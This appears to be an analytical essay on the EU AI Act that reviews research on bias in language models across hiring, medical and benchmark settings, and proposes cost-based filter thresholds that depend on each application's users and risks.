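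In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether bias persists after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to predict occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterwards at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

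Most of the correlation between bias in a model and bias in its applications came from the fine-tuning data, which contained many of the same stereotypes as the original training data. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the model's own bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%, which the researchers describe as a slight increase in the classifier's bias. After the researchers corrected RoBERTa's word representations, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

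Balancing the numbers of men and women in the fine-tuning data did not help much either, so the original training still played some part. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) also reports more success with correcting a model before fine-tuning. It used an extra round of training against bias, which may last better than a mathematical correction to the word representations.

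### Evidence from newer models

Companies now often adapt a language model just by writing instructions for it, and results from fine-tuned models may not apply to models adapted this way. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial "trick tests" with realistic writing tasks in seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. The models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for learners of English, each about a person in one of 40 occupations. The researchers counted how often the person was male or female.

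The Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights was the least biased of the three Llama 2 models on all three trick tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks with three measures each). Picking one of the three models at random for each comparison would find the least biased one three times on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so low bias in bedtime stories was a poor predictor of low bias in user profiles.

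Apple researchers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured bias in Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models before and after giving them instructions for a task. The correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 for gender and 0.98 for age, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The researchers used the same benchmark sentences and bias measure before and after, which makes the comparison cleaner but a high correlation more likely.

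For gender, Sivakumar and colleagues compared 40 occupations within each model, so their correlations show whether the pattern of stereotypes persists, even if the bias shrinks. Suppose a model is biased towards men by 40 points for carpenters and 20 for drivers, and towards women by 30 for nurses. If instructions reduce these figures to 20, 10 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1 although the bias has halved. Similarly, the largest Llama 3 model's average bias fell from 22% to 10%, while the correlation was 0.94. A provider would also need to know how much bias remained and whether another model would be less biased.

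*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares eight recent models on two tests using Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. In the first, each model was given only a surname and had to divide 100 points between possible social backgrounds. In the second, the models scored applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid who had identical qualifications but different surnames.

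| Model | Extra points for high status with an elite surname | Effect of an elite surname on decisions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

In five of the eight models, including the first two in the table, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between the two tests across all eight models was 0.20, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The tasks were also artificial and gave the models clear evidence about each applicant, which probably reduced the influence of stereotypes. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can encode a stereotype without acting on it, but weak evidence that encoded stereotypes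 and decisions are generally unrelated.

### Bias in CV screening

Studies of hiring differ even on which group benefits. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three embedding models to rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of their tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not measure the size of the advantage.

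Chat models that make a yes-or-no decision give different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job adverts. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, which gives a gap of

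(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

This is larger than the gap of 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. None of the newer models significantly favoured White applicants. Nine of the 13 favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results were too weak to survive a correction for testing many models. Most of the newer models also favoured women:

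| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points for White applicants | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black applicants | 2.12 points for women |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training against bias overcorrected at first and then improved. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any company trained its models.

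Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that models that seem fair in a simple hiring test can be biased in a more realistic one. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, treated applicants almost equally when the prompt was simple and included an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female applicants, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias. The bias appeared even when the CV had no name but listed a college with mostly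 Black students.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of invented examples, they found the direction u along which a model's activity differed most between, say, Black and White applicants. They moved every applicant to the midpoint b between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the model's activity before the edit and v′ is its activity after. If the average position along u is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the edit moves every applicant to 2. It usually reduced the gap to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%, and most models lost little general ability. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so a software firm that uses a model over the internet cannot make it alone.

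In other tests, Black people fared worse or the direction of the bias varied. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job-seekers and rated their interest in adverts. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, the characters described as Black gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 out of 10, with almost no difference between men and women. This measures how models imagine applicants, not whom they would hire, but it would matter to an employer that uses a model to test its adverts. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares CVs that have names with otherwise identical CVs without them. Some models scored CVs lower if they had a name, whatever group it suggested, and others scored them higher. Comparing only the groups with each other would miss this effect, which could be unfair if only some applicants' CVs had names.

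### Bias in medical tasks

Medical software can be high-risk under the Act's product route. *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2025) tested five models on two medical tasks. In the first, the models invented patients with each of ten diseases, and the researchers compared the patients' races with US health statistics. In the second, the models listed likely diagnoses for ten real emergency cases, with the patient described in turn as Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers checked whether the experts' top three diagnoses ranked higher or lower depending on the patient's race. They compared all six pairs of races in each of the ten cases, which gave 60 comparisons per model.

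| Model | Deviation from real statistics (average chi-square) | Significant differences in diagnosis, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 152 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 164 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 170 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 184 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 211 | 2 |

All five models invented patients whose races did not match the statistics. Gemini's patients matched least, but it had only two differences in diagnosis. Grok was in the middle at inventing patients but had the most differences in diagnosis. A hospital that chose a model by the patients it invented could therefore be misled about its bias in diagnosis.

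At the usual 5% threshold, about three of 60 diagnosis comparisons would be significant by chance even if a model ignored race, so only Grok's eight significant differences clearly exceed that number. The results also do not show which group would receive worse care.

The researchers then connected DeepSeek V3 to a web search and a database of real cases with experts' diagnoses. The average difference between racial groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16, but one comparison became statistically significant when none had been before. The average may have fallen partly because the model could look up similar cases. Even so, what the developers built around the model made it less biased by one measure and more biased by another.

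### What a benchmark score can tell a provider

The best-known attempt to turn the AI Act into tests for language models is COMPL-AI (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They translated the Act's principles into technical requirements, chose benchmarks for each, and scored 12 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Their bias tests include BBQ and a test of whether a model's predictions of people's income depend on sex. COMPL-AI is not an official standard, and a good score gives a provider no presumption of compliance.

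Such a score is still useful as an early check. If a model predicts income unfairly, a firm that wants to use it to assess borrowers has good reason to test it further or choose another. Scores on the same benchmark can also show that a new version of a model is worse than the last, which the firm might not otherwise notice.

A benchmark score does not give the provider of a hiring tool the figures it needs, such as shortlisting rates for men and women under the provider's own instructions. It can also lead a firm to choose the wrong model. Llama 4 Maverick associated elite surnames with high status much less than Gemini 3.6 Flash did, so a firm that relied on the surname test would prefer Llama. Yet Llama's decisions slightly favoured elite surnames, and Gemini's did not. Llama's scores for applicants were also off by 58 points on average, compared with 1.4 for Gemini, so it would have been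 a poor choice even without bias.

The provider could use the benchmark to shortlist models and then test the finished tool with realistic CVs and job adverts. The second test matters more for the high-risk duties because those duties apply to the system.

### The case for correcting the model

As the AI Now Institute argued, every product built on a model may inherit its flaws. Suppose ten employers use unrelated tools, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten tools share a model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. Real products would fall in between, since they use different instructions and criteria. Testing each tool separately would not reveal that they all wrongly reject the same people.

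There is also evidence that correcting a model's bias can make its applications fairer. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three small models to give balanced answers to questions such as whether women or men more often struggle to repay loans. In Llama 3.1, the probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 78% to 53%. They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk, without further correction for bias. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons.

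Many of the improvements were small, however, and some gaps grew. For credit risk, the gap between men and women in Llama's favourable predictions rose from 5.0 to 11.8 percentage points. Correcting the model and balancing the task's data together sometimes worked much better than doing either alone. When Llama supplied the input to a simpler program that predicted employment, the gender gap was 8.4 points. Correcting the model reduced it to 7.1 and balancing the data reduced it to 8.0, but doing both reduced it to 1.4. These results support asking both model companies and the firms that build on their models to reduce bias.

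Small firms may also have few ways to correct bias themselves, since many can only change the instructions they give a model. Sivakumar and colleagues found that one method of changing instructions cut Llama 3 8B's average bias from about 27% to 6%, but others slightly increased it, and no method worked consistently across models and groups of people.

A firm can test a hiring tool for bias using pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name. About 1,000 pairs would give it an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5's. With real applicants, it would need about 6,500 in each group if a quarter of them made the shortlist. Abdullah X's whole comparison of eight models cost about $7 in computing. Designing realistic tests takes more skill, but a model company or a public body could do much of that work once for everyone. Someone still has to run the tests on the tool as each employer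 has set it up, because an employer's description of its own culture can be enough to bring bias back.

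## Could the class of an application decide how strictly a language model is filtered?

The risk class of an application could sensibly determine how thoroughly a company must test its filters and justify their settings, but it is too coarse to determine how much the filters should block. The AI Act has no general rule that ties the strictness of filtering to the class, though parts of it suggest such a link. Gasiola and colleagues note that, within the high-risk class, the requirements scale with a system's intended purpose and the risks it actually poses. A lawmaker who wanted a general rule could require fixed safeguards in the model and adjustable ones in each application.

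### A fixed base and adjustable filters

The base would protect against harms that no ordinary use justifies, such as child sexual abuse material or instructions for making a dangerous virus. A tutor, a hiring tool and a shop's chatbot need neither, so the model company could remove such material from the training data and train the model to refuse requests for it without making the model worse for these uses. A few users are exceptions. For example, the European Parliament and Council accept in Recital 13 of the Digital Omnibus that authorities may legitimately generate abuse material to investigate crimes. These authorities could use a separate, closely guarded system, so the base would stay the same for everyone else.

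The base filter would not remove insults, descriptions of violence or frank text about sex, because some legitimate products need a model that understands them. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on text containing less abuse were worse at recognising it.

Everything around the model would then vary with the application. The risk class would set the procedure, so the provider of a high-risk system would have to test it for bias, give reasons for its filter settings and arrange for a person to review important decisions, while the provider of a minimal-risk system could do much less. The settings themselves would depend on who the users are, what they need to read and what happens when the filter makes a mistake.

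| Filtering point | Responsible party | What changes with the use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model company | Nothing; the filter removes only what no ordinary use justifies |
| Refusal training | Model company | Default refusals, except those in the base |
| Input filter | Whoever runs the system | Which prompts it blocks, and at what estimated probability of harm |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the system | The same for answers, and whether it blocks them or sends them to a person |
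| Application rules and bias tests | Provider of the application | The criteria, the groups compared and the size of the test |
| Human review | Deployer, with tools from the provider | Which decisions a person checks, and whether before or after they take effect |

Bias tests and human review would matter most for a hiring tool, since its output is usually polite. The provider of a children's tutor would put more of its effort into input and output filters.

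### When should a filter block?

Suppose a filter estimates the probability p that a text is harmful. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful text and W the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected cost of letting the text through = p × M

expected cost of blocking it = (1 − p) × W

Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W. Adding p × W to both sides gives p × (W + M) > W, so the filter should block when

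p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the provider just has to judge how many wrongly blocked texts would be as bad as one missed harmful text. It does not have to value either error in euros. The costs in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works.

| Application | M (assumed) | W (assumed) | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's tutor | 50 | 1 | 1/51, or about 0.02 |
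| Tool for content moderators | 1 | 4 | 4/5, or 0.8 |

Reading graphic abuse in a maths lesson may badly upset a child. If the filter blocks a harmless question instead, the child can usually rephrase it. Moderators expect to read abuse as part of their job. If the filter hides a post from them, they cannot assess it, and it may stay online.

If a text has a 30% probability of being harmful, the expected loss for the tutor is 15 if the filter lets it through and 0.7 if the filter blocks it. For the moderation tool, the expected losses are 0.3 and 2.8, so the filter should show the text to the moderator but block it for the child. If the moderation tool used the tutor's setting, it would hide most of what its users have to read.

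Yet the two products probably belong to the same risk class. Annex III lists neither helping children with practice exercises nor helping moderators read posts, and if both products answer users in a chat window, they have the same transparency duties. The high-risk class is just as mixed. It includes software that marks the exams of 14-year-olds and software that helps the police judge the reliability of evidence, and the second may have to quote death threats. A law that set one threshold per class would therefore be wrong for at least one product in each pair.

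The rule works only if p is a real probability, and a classifier's score often is not. The provider would have to check that about 2% of the texts with a score of 0.02 are harmful, which takes many labelled examples. It would also have to check this separately for texts about different groups of people. If the classifier scores harmless sentences too high whenever they contain the word "gay", the tutor may be unable to talk about some pupils' families.

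A provider can also send doubtful texts to a person. If a review counts as a loss of R and the reviewer is always right, review is better than letting the text through when p > R/M, and better than blocking it when p < 1 − R/W. With an assumed R of 0.5, the moderation tool would send texts with p between 0.5 and 0.875 to a senior colleague, and the tutor would send those with p between 0.01 and 0.5 to a teacher. But a child will not wait an hour for help with fractions. Once the delay makes a review about as bad as a wrongly blocked answer, the tutor should block doubtful answers instead, and a teacher can look through them later to improve the filter.

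The rule applies to one text at a time, so it cannot correct a biased shortlist. The scheme therefore needs bias tests as well as thresholds.

### What precaution means in EU law

Nobody knows M and W exactly, and for new products even p may be a guess. For such uncertainty, EU law has the *precautionary principle*, which lets authorities restrict something that may be dangerous before scientists have established how great the danger is. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, traces the principle to Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the environment. The EU also applies it to food, consumer policy and health.

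The main guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Authorities may rely on the principle only after they have identified a possible harm, evaluated the available evidence and found that it leaves the risk too uncertain. It never justifies an arbitrary decision. Any measure they take should be:

- proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen
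- non-discriminatory
- consistent with measures in similar areas
- based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
- open to review as the science develops.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a similar test that the EU courts apply. Authorities may impose objective, non-discriminatory restrictions if studies cannot settle whether a risk exists or how large it is, but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises.

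It is doubtful how far the precautionary tradition extends to language models. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that EU digital law has moved away from it. Laws on food or chemicals rest on scientific estimates of physical harm, whereas the AI Act and the Digital Services Act measure risks against fundamental rights and democracy, because digital harms are diffuse and hard to quantify. Vargas and De Gregorio still see elements of precaution in the AI Act's bans and in its technical threshold for models with systemic risk. Teichmann's *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality. The precautionary principle is therefore a reasonable guide for designing a filtering rule, but it does not itself oblige a provider to filter.

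It is also a better guide for some harms than others. It may take years to find out whether years of talking to a companion chatbot damage teenagers' mental health, and lawmakers may have to act before then. It is also uncertain at first whether a hiring tool scores CVs differently when only the name changes, but a test with invented CVs can usually reveal a sizeable gap within days. A provider that can remove its uncertainty so easily should run the test, and has little excuse for installing a blunt filter instead.

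The European Commission distinguishes the caution of decision-makers from the caution that scientists build into their estimates. This matters for the threshold rule because a provider can be cautious at several points. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, it can use the upper end of the plausible range of probabilities instead of the best estimate. Suppose a text has an estimated 1% chance of being harmful, with a plausible range up to 3%. The tutor's filter, which blocks above 2%, would pass the text on the best estimate and block it on the cautious one, while the moderation tool would pass it either way. If the provider had already raised M "to be safe", it would be adding caution twice, and an authority that saw only the final threshold could not tell how much caution it contained. It would be clearer to estimate p as accurately as possible and add the caution openly afterwards.

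Lawmakers would also have to respect proportionality, a binding principle of EU law. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) summarises it as requiring EU measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A duty to make a hiring tool withhold every explanation that mentions pregnancy would fail the suitability test, because it would leave the tool's ranking unchanged. A duty to block all discussion of sex in a health chatbot for teenagers might be suitable for preventing abuse, but it would not be necessary if a narrower filter worked as well.

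### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

Among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, Article 9, on risk management, is the closest to the threshold rule. The final text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Article 9*, requires that the risk remaining after all safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall.

Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, illustrates the procedure with a language model that produces toxic text. The provider first tries to remove the problem through design, for instance by fine-tuning the model. If that isn't enough, the provider adds controls such as a safety filter. It also informs users about the remaining risk and trains them where appropriate. Then it assesses the risk again. Schuett concludes that the provider must stop developing and deploying the system if it cannot reduce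 the risk to an acceptable level. Schuett wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act keeps these three kinds of measure.

Following an international safety guide, Schuett defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. This definition contains no numerical threshold for the provider to apply, and Schuett acknowledges that "how fair is fair enough?" is an open question. In their recruitment checklist, Punzi and colleagues therefore ask the provider to write its own definition of acceptable risk and explain why each remaining risk meets it.

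While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised the Commission's draft for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from the EU's rules on medical devices, where the Commission had once insisted that cost should play no part in deciding how far to reduce a risk. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks, and one consultant advised keeping the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI companies to hide their trade-offs in the same way. They preferred a test of reasonableness, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the product's usefulness.

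The final Act is a compromise between the European Parliament and the Council. Providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. That phrase comes from Parliament's amendments, but lawmakers left out Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Article 9(3) instead limits the whole duty to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate through design, development or technical information (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which is nearly the limit the Council had proposed.

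Taken literally, "technically feasible" would require a provider to lower the filter's threshold to zero, which is always feasible and would make the tutor safe but stop it from ever answering. Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss a comparable case from guidance on medical devices. A manufacturer could make an electrosurgical tool safer by reducing its power until it no longer cut properly, but the guidance does not require this, because patients would lose more than they gained. By the same reasoning, a provider should not have to use a filter that makes its product useless. But if the best available filter still leaves a risk that outweighs the benefits, the provider should not sell the system.

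### When does uncertainty justify a stricter filter?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not want costs and risks to count equally. In their view, decision-makers should resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. They recommend a test from British safety law, under which a company may leave out a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. One can add this to the threshold rule by multiplying the cost of a missed harm by a factor k:

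p > W / (W + k × M)

With k = 3, the moderation tool's threshold falls from 0.8 to 4/7, or about 0.57, and the tutor's falls from 0.02 to 0.007.

This extra weight makes sense when a wrongly blocked text causes only financial loss or inconvenience, but it is harder to defend when the block affects someone's rights. If a health chatbot for teenagers misses a harmful answer, a child may get hurt. If it wrongly blocks a question about contraception or coming out, it withholds information that the teenager may have nowhere else to look for, and freedom of information is a fundamental right too. With assumed weights of M = 10 for a missed harm and W = 5 for a wrongful block, the threshold is one third. Tripling only M lowers it to 0.14, but tripling both, because both concern rights, leaves it at one third. In that case, uncertainty about harm to rights is not a reason for a stricter filter, because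 a stricter filter also causes more harm to rights.

The two kinds of error may also harm different people. Stranisci and colleagues found that three recent filters flagged mentions of transgender people far more often than mentions of other people. A lower threshold might protect most users slightly while making the chatbot nearly useless for a few. The average cost W would hardly show this, so the provider should calculate both kinds of error for each group. The European Commission's guidance on precaution supports this, since it calls for treating comparable situations alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference. Two equally harmless questions are comparable even if one contains the word "transgender".

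Someone still has to choose the numbers. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility", but Article 9 leaves it largely to engineers and managers, guided by standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to make judgements about fundamental rights, and want regulators and affected groups to take part in making them. Under the layered scheme, an authority could publish a range for the ratio of M to W for common products, and a provider could depart from it if it gave reasons.

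### Shared training data and downloadable models

One objection is that the scheme puts too little protection in the training data, where it would be most durable. A company filters its training data once for all uses, so if it keeps abusive text to make the model useful to moderators, a children's tutor built on the same model also runs on one that has learned to produce abuse.

The size of this problem depends on the later filters. If a model produces an abusive answer once in 1,000 times and the tutor's output filter catches 95% of these, children would see 50 abusive answers per million. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the strictest data filter roughly halved toxic output, which would reduce the number to about 25 if the output filter still caught the same share. But raising the output filter's success rate from 95% to 97.5% would achieve the same for the tutor without affecting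 the moderation tool. It is therefore usually better to keep contested material in the training data and improve the tutor's own filter. If that filter cannot reach the necessary standard, the provider can choose a different model, perhaps one trained specially for children.

Downloadable models pose a more serious difficulty, because users can switch off the filters around them and retrain the models to refuse less. The scheme still works when a business downloads a model to build a tutor, because the business runs the filters and is responsible for them, but it does not work when someone downloads a model to misuse it. Only the base filtering of the training data then offers some protection, and even that may not last if the person has suitable data for retraining.

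The company that publishes the weights should therefore assess the model as if every removable safeguard were gone. It also has reason to be cautious before release because the Commission expects authorities to review precautionary measures as evidence improves, and a company can revise a filter on its own servers but not weights it has already published. This would justify a wider base for downloadable models than for those available only through a company's servers, although some users with legitimate reasons to want the missing knowledge would have to go without it.

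### Providers who understate the use

If lighter filtering is cheaper, providers have a reason to describe their products as harmless. A company might sell a tutor as a "study helper for adults" and set its filter threshold at 0.3, knowing that half its users are twelve. The Commission's proposed rule on broadly marketed assistants addresses part of this problem. DLA Piper points out that under that rule, a disclaimer in the terms of service may not be enough to keep a product out of the high-risk class. But the study helper might not be high-risk however the company describes it.

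The scheme would have to account for how people use a product as well as its label. It could follow Schuett's reading of Article 9, under which a risk counts as "known" if the provider could have discovered it with reasonable effort, and the provider must also evaluate risks that appear after release, including those from uses it never intended. If a sample of conversations showed that many users were asking about primary-school homework, the provider would have to recalculate its threshold with a child's M. An authority with good reason to doubt the description could also make the provider prove it. The European Commission allows shifting the burden of proof this way in particular cases, though not as a general rule.

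Providers could still engage in "risk hacking" by choosing convenient values for M and W. This would be harder if they had to submit the costs, the calibration tests and the resulting threshold together, because an authority could then change one assumption and check whether the filter would still be defensible.

### Companion and advice chatbots

Setting filters by risk class alone would work worst for chatbots that offer companionship or life advice. These usually fall outside Annex III, so they would get the lightest safeguards, although their users may be lonely, ill or very young. Setting filters by context would correct this, but lawmakers would first have to make it a legal duty.

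Some existing rules help. If a chatbot is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the first means of examining it. This does not apply to smaller companion apps. Their providers can adopt the high-risk procedures voluntarily, and Schuett argues that a company with an existing risk management system can extend it to other products at little extra cost. That is a good argument for a firm with both a hiring tool and a chatbot, but not for a start-up whose only product is a companion app.

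The threshold rule also works poorly for these products because their harm can build up from many small effects. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly. Suppose a companion chatbot sends 100 messages a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pushing a vulnerable user towards a harmful decision. Even the tutor's strict filter would pass every message, since 0.0001 is far below its threshold of 0.02. Over a year of 36,500 messages, the chance of at least one such push is about 97%. The provider would have to track how users fare over weeks and perhaps change the product, for example by limiting session length.

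Kuenzler and Schmid argue that none of the EU's current rules were written to account for the possibility that language models might change people's political opinions and votes. A chatbot giving political advice can favour one side through what it mentions first or leaves out, without writing anything false or offensive that a filter could catch. They add that training a model to avoid certain content can inadvertently introduce more bias of this kind.

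A regulator that set a maximum permitted slant would almost certainly have to decide which views are neutral, and that would threaten freedom of expression. It could more safely require large providers to publish how their models answer a fixed set of political questions, so that users and competitors can compare them. Kuenzler and Schmid also look to competition policy, since a slanted chatbot has less influence when people can easily use several others.
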